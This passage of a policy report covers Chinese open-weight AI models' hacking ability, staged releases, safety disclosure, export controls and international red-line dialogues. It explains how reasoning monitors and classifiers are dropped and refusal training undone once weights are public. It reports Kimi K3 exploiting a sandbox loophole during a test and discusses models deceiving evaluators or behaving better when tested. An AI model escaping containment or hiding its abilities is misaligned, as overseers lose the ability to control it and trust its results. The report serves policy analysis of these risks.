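| CyberGym: finding known flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: building exploits (score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's narrow lead on CyberGym made headlines but means little, because Zhipu ran the 1,507 tasks only once, and with that many tasks chance alone can move a score by about a point. The two exploit tests are more informative. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on one and more than tripled it on the other, but stayed well behind the American models.

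The ExploitGym row uses a six-hour limit, but Zhipu calculated the hours from each model's output speed instead of measuring them. The Italian technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* that Zhipu does not list the American models among those it ran on that test, so their scores probably came from elsewhere. noze also credits Zhipu with describing the method in enough detail for others to contest it.

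Zhipu said it would release the model in stages. Security partners would first evaluate it in controlled settings. Zhipu would then open API access and, after further safety work, release the weights about two weeks later. Axios described access in the meantime as limited to selected partners, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported on launch day that the model was already available in Zhipu's coding subscription. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) probably explains the discrepancy. It reported that Zhipu reserved only the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, which would mean ordinary subscribers had the model from the start, behind filters.

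Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing open weights. But Zhipu had already said it "will publish" the complete weights once the evaluations were finished, and it did not name any result that would lead it to withhold them.

Zhipu announced on the evening of 28 August that the GLM-5.3 weights were available, though noze dates the upload itself to 25 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the release followed two extra weeks of safety evaluation. The model card has pages of notes on coding and hacking benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation, so it is hard to tell what changed in those two weeks.

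GLM-5.2 came with the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone do almost anything with the model. The new licence is nearly as permissive, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Zhipu security review before it sells access to the model as a service. This requirement affects a few giant cloud providers but wouldn't stop a criminal from running the model on a rented server. Zhipu had released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with its weights a day earlier, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), and kept the MIT licence for it. By 2 September, people had downloaded the smaller model almost five times as often as the full one.

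### Why open weights lose their safeguards

Zhipu had three main defences on its own service: a classifier that screened requests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and training that taught the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training come with the weights. The classifier and monitor are separate programs running on Zhipu's computers, so someone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out.

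Users can change an open-weight model, including its refusal training. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University found that a modest number of unsafe examples can undo safety training. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute calls such training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. The developer also cannot ban a user, fix a weakness in every copy, or withdraw the model. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

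The two-week delay therefore provided extra time, mostly for defenders. Interconnects argues more bluntly that this type of safety "barely matters" when open weights are on the way.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model in the meantime. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published on 23 July, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations.

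K3's ability was more limited. ExploitBench uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capability.

The second test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is evidence about small, poorly protected companies but not much evidence about a bank. One success in ten is still worrying because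 an attacker can run the model as many times as they can pay for.

Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, four days after the report, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that K3 also exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, during a cybersecurity test by the American company Frontier Security.

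Moonshot intervened much earlier with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised, while keeping general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

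This is a better safeguard for an open-weight model than training it to refuse, which leaves the skill in place. If the model never learned the skill properly, somebody has to teach it, which takes data, expertise and computing power. The Peking University finding that models drift back towards their pre-training is also less of a problem, because pre-training taught the model less of the skill.

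The effect was modest, though. A model that learns to program well also learns much of what a hacker needs, and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the test. Moonshot's stated aim, according to AsiaOne, was only to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than every existing AI model. Under this rule, Moonshot can publish a stronger open model each time an American company releases a stronger closed one.

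### The argument over openness

In a July 2026 internal memo, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie argued for openness on security grounds. He wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026).

There is some good evidence in favour of open models. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open model, because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests. AISI worries about open weights but says it needs them for some of its own safety research. Users can also run an open model privately, and no supplier can cut them off.

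Zhipu also points to the 2,436 vulnerabilities its models have found in 269 open-source projects. This work is useful but gives weaker support to Tang's argument, because Zhipu could have done the scanning without publishing any weights.

Critics reply that a mistaken release cannot be undone. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The current gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes opening models in tiers, and only where credible evidence shows that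 developers can reduce the risks.

A senior Zhipu engineer gave Cheung and Wang a different defence, arguing that few actors have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This may be right about wars between states, but extortion gangs need far less computing power. Hardware requirements are also falling. GLM-5.3 is about a third of K3's size, and within days of its release volunteers had published compressed versions that run on cheaper machines.

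Both sides have money at stake. Brockman's company sells closed models. Li Zixuan, who runs product strategy at Zhipu, has said that a Chinese company must be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Moonshot also has a practical reason to release open weights, which let other companies serve the customers it cannot. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscriptions after three days because it had run out of computing capacity.

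Tang is right that openness helps outsiders find problems. His argument is much weaker on fixing them, because finding a dangerous ability in a published model does not give anyone a way to remove it from copies already downloaded.

### How much testing the companies disclose

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. Four of the nine developers, Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu, are in Beijing. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found such results for 31 models. Only nine of the 857, or 1.1 percent, had results at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

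The figures cover only published tests. Companies must have run others privately, since any model that went through national filing needed a security self-assessment. Those assessments deal mostly with forbidden content, so publishing them would not tell outsiders much about hacking or loss of control. The count also seems to give a minor variant from 2022 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, which makes the percentage look worse than it would for frontier models alone. Still, nine releases in almost six years is very few under any weighting.

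Disclosure has improved since the count ended. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek paid an outside party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Tencent is based in Shenzhen and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, so Beijing's companies now have other Chinese companies to catch up with.

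Concordia AI avoids the disclosure problem by testing the models itself for its Frontier AI Risk Monitor. The monitor plots capability against safety for 47 Chinese and foreign frontier models in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The most worrying models are those that are capable but have poor safeguards. In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. After launching a second version on 19 July, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from the new version's methods.

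According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both capability and safety, and most of the gap between the United States and China disappears without them. The monitor's results therefore don't show that American companies are generally careful and Chinese ones careless. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, who studies jailbreaks, also finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, but he ranks Chinese models as easier to break than Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok.

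### Export controls from both governments

The central government may take some release decisions away from the companies. Cheung and Wang write that by July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would mostly stay closed.

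In October the government published draft export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. If officials apply the restriction to general-purpose models, it could greatly affect Zhipu, which advertises that ability. Concordia AI concluded that the draft would not end open-weight releases. The motive is uncertain. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether the earlier talk of restrictions came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing Chinese know-how to foreigners. A rule meant to protect know-how might keep a model from foreign users without strengthening its safeguards.

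American controls restrict the supply of chips. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. *GLM-5* reports that the company trained GLM-5, the predecessor of the 2026 models described here, entirely on Huawei chips. Newer American rules also cover computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Chinese labs have adapted, but this takes engineering time, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes. A lab that is short of chips also has less computing power to spare for safety tests.

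None of this stops weights from spreading once a company has posted them. The US government had no legal means of stopping this when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. They argue that the chip shortage makes releasing weights more attractive, because developers elsewhere improve the models on their own hardware and Chinese chipmakers can tune their chips to the models. If so, American policy has slowed the training of Chinese models but has also given companies like Zhipu and Moonshot another reason to publish them.

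## How Beijing takes part in international AI safety dialogues

Because nobody can recall published weights, a limit on dangerous models does little good if only one country adopts it. Scientists in Beijing have been discussing shared limits with foreign colleagues since at least 2023. They have mostly done so in Track II dialogues, which are talks between scholars, former officials and other private experts. (Official talks are Track I.)

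Universities, think tanks and charities convene unofficial dialogues and choose the participants. Participants speak for themselves and cannot commit their governments to anything, so a retired diplomat can suggest ideas that a serving one could not. Some dialogues end in a public statement, others only in private notes. Officials learn of the conclusions from participants who brief them or who already advise the government, as Xue Lan does.

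Some of these talks are secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the news site DailyAI. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were reportedly absent, so the Western labs were talking mainly to people who did not build frontier models.

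### The red lines of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more open, because the scientists who attend publish a joint statement. The first meeting was in England in October 2023, and the second was in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. BAAI hosted the Beijing meeting with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research group FAR.AI, according to the group's notice, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

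Twenty-four people signed the statement, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao. Fu Ying, Xue Lan, BAAI's leaders and some British government officials also signed. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the signatures of Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance were more surprising, because neither had previously expressed much concern about frontier risks. It also noted that the statement committed their companies to nothing concrete.

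IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

| Red line | No AI system should... |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which also rules out building new systems at least as capable |
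| Power seeking | take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines |

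The line on cyberattacks is probably the easiest to test, since researchers can have a model attack a simulated network. Kimi K3, from the Beijing lab Moonshot, completed one such attack, and a real company the size of the simulated target could easily suffer serious losses. But the statement does not specify how much money counts as serious or how often a model must succeed, so Moonshot could dispute a critic's claim that the model has already crossed the line.

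Researchers can test for weapons risk by comparing what people manage with and without a model's help on harmless stand-in tasks, but somebody still has to decide what "substantially" means. "Unduly" is harder to apply, because an agent that asks for more computing time to finish a job is increasing its power a little, and no measurement can settle whether the increase is undue. Deception is the hardest to test, because a model that was good at it would fool the people running the test. The other four tests depend on the deception test, since a model that hides its abilities can pass them all.

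The line on self-improvement is awkward for a different reason. Developers already use models to write training code and generate examples for the next model to learn from. The wording allows this as long as people approve the work and take part in it. If a laboratory signs off on a month of research and lets agents do all of it, it has approved the work but not assisted, so on a literal reading the system has crossed the line. The condition also concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a laboratory could be over the line with a model that it never allows to work unsupervised.

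To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The signatories also asked companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

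China's filing system already gives the central government some of this power, but it applies to public services, not to training runs.

### From Venice to Shanghai

The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers to the Beijing red lines and adds "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

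This improves on the Beijing text, because a test that detects only that a model has already crossed a red line comes too late. It is also far stricter than anything companies do now, including Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3.

The Venice statement also proposes that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" (conditions that trigger a response). It calls for research into ways for states to check each other's claims, such as through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. These checks matter more between rivals than between allies. The signatories argued that trusted verification had made other international agreements possible despite geopolitical tension.

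The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Shanghai in July 2025. More than 20 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the resulting "Shanghai Consensus" on 25 July, according to an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. Its first measure is safety evaluation before release, with outside assessors taking part. The Shanghai Consensus also calls for red lines on how systems behave, based on both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. A careful laboratory would not necessarily cross a red line if its model had a dangerous ability but showed no sign of using it. Applying these red lines requires measuring inclination, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

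### Military AI and BAAI's conference

Since 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held a narrower dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, described the talks in a joint 2020 article. The two teams had discussed putting some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and keeping people responsible for decisions to attack.

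The two institutions later published a shared glossary of AI terms. A glossary is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of models that escape human control, while a Chinese official hears a proposal about political stability.

BAAI's annual conference in Beijing is a much bigger public event, and its forums on AI safety have attracted well-known foreign speakers. In June 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the conference by video link that aligning advanced AI would need researchers from around the world, including China, and Hinton also spoke. The conference is unlikely to produce an agreement, but engineers who build Chinese models hear about AI safety there.

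### What Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng argue

Yao worries most about deception. In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate.

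Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, has argued for reserving a minimum share of AI research spending for safety. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, later backed the idea and suggested at least 10 or 15 percent. He compared AI developers with makers of nuclear power equipment, who he said spend 95 percent of their research costs on safety. He also wanted every future model to undergo safety certification. Both men had signed IDAIS statements asking for a third, more than either proposed individually.

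Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue also co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal Science with Bengio, Hinton and others. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

Zeng Yi goes further than most of his colleagues. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and told the UN Security Council the same year that AI could cause human extinction. On 30 April 2026, he and Xue appeared with two Western academics at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the US Capitol. According to MIRI, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it.

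Xue was more diplomatic. In the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he calls international efforts "fragmented" because the risks are uncertain, the technology moves faster than regulation, and rivalry keeps the major AI countries apart. He rejects the idea that China and the United States are in an AI race, because a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries ahead. He wants the two governments to take practical steps, including setting common safety standards and protocols for emergencies.

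Sanders also asked Xue what China does about AI risks. Xue listed its data and cybersecurity laws, the 2023 generative AI measures and companies' voluntary commitments. He said officials should act quickly, fix the holes later, and avoid heavy punishment unless the public interest is in clear danger. That is a fair description of Chinese practice, but it doesn't fit well with Zeng's warning, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, there may be no chance to fix the holes later.

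### Concordia AI

Concordia AI acts as an intermediary between the scientists and their foreign audience. The company tests models for its risk monitor, translates Chinese writing on AI risk, and runs a safety forum at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and gave other guests the first edition of the company's report, *State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July with an interactive website.

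Concordia AI promotes cooperation, which gives it a reason to make China look concerned about safety, but it also publishes evidence of limited concern. For example, its publication AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely to happen soon.

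In October 2026, a delegation from the company briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. Citing Politico, Maxwell (2026) says in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the discussions covered whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs the company's international work, said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. Ng could tell them what Chinese experts think, but only the central government can say what China would do.

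### The official dialogue

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted US export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

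Direct talks then stopped until Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, when the two sides agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman who placed the session under the trade consultation mechanism. That setting makes it easier to swap safety promises for chips, a kind of bargain the Carnegie Endowment had warned about.

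At a White House summit later that month, Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The two official accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". The White House promised another exchange "by" November, and the Chinese side "in" November.

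Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted a more serious gap: the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese laboratory found an agent copying itself onto outside servers, the published wording would not oblige the central government to report it, even though the Beijing red lines treat that ability as unacceptable.

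Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. In his speech, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. At the summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation and Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

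The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, first as requiring people to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as requiring them only for launching a "major military operation". The second version would let an army automate many smaller attacks. The evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November session of the dialogue.

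Neither the Chinese nor the US government has agreed to slow AI development. In September, when American AI leaders renewed their calls for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Trump also attacked the calls, and before the White House summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

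### Did the scientists move the governments?

On the second day of the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI. Zhang Ya-Qin later said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policy. His remark appears in FAR.AI's notice on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Both claims come from participants, and a policy document that cited the red lines would be much better evidence of influence on policy.

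Official statements have moved closer to the scientists' views. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the premier, Li Qiang, argued that humans should always control AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the event. The national internet regulator's latest safety framework recognises loss of control and the use of AI in biological threats as risks. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Singer and colleagues offer a plausible explanation in their Carnegie study: safety became a legitimate policy topic in China partly because prominent Chinese experts took part in international forums and statements, although safety still ranked below economic growth.

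The evidence better supports other causes for the decision to open official talks. A participant from the Biden administration recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave the idea "a cold shoulder". In this account, China changed course because other countries were looking to it and the United States for leadership and it saw little downside. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, link the case for new talks in 2026 to security fears over Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Governments have had crisis hotlines since the Cold War, so they could have thought of the incident channel without IDAIS, even though it resembles the incident reporting proposed in Venice.

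Lee doubts that the people who worry about frontier risk have much power in China. The security and industrial bureaucracies have far more authority and different concerns. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk that put political security first, including faked videos of leaders that might cause unrest. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control".

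In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that China's leaders will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He wants the United States to keep the dialogue narrow while putting maximum pressure on China through export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should build a common understanding of AI's risks and opportunities before anyone tries to negotiate specific outcomes.

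That is a good argument for an incident channel, which is useful even between governments that distrust each other. It is a weaker argument for hoping that talks will lead countries to adopt the red lines, because a country that keeps to them could fall behind one that only pretends to. The verification research proposed in Venice would help and does not depend on good faith. McGuire may be right about China's intentions, but American policy has not tested them, since Trump also opposes global rules.
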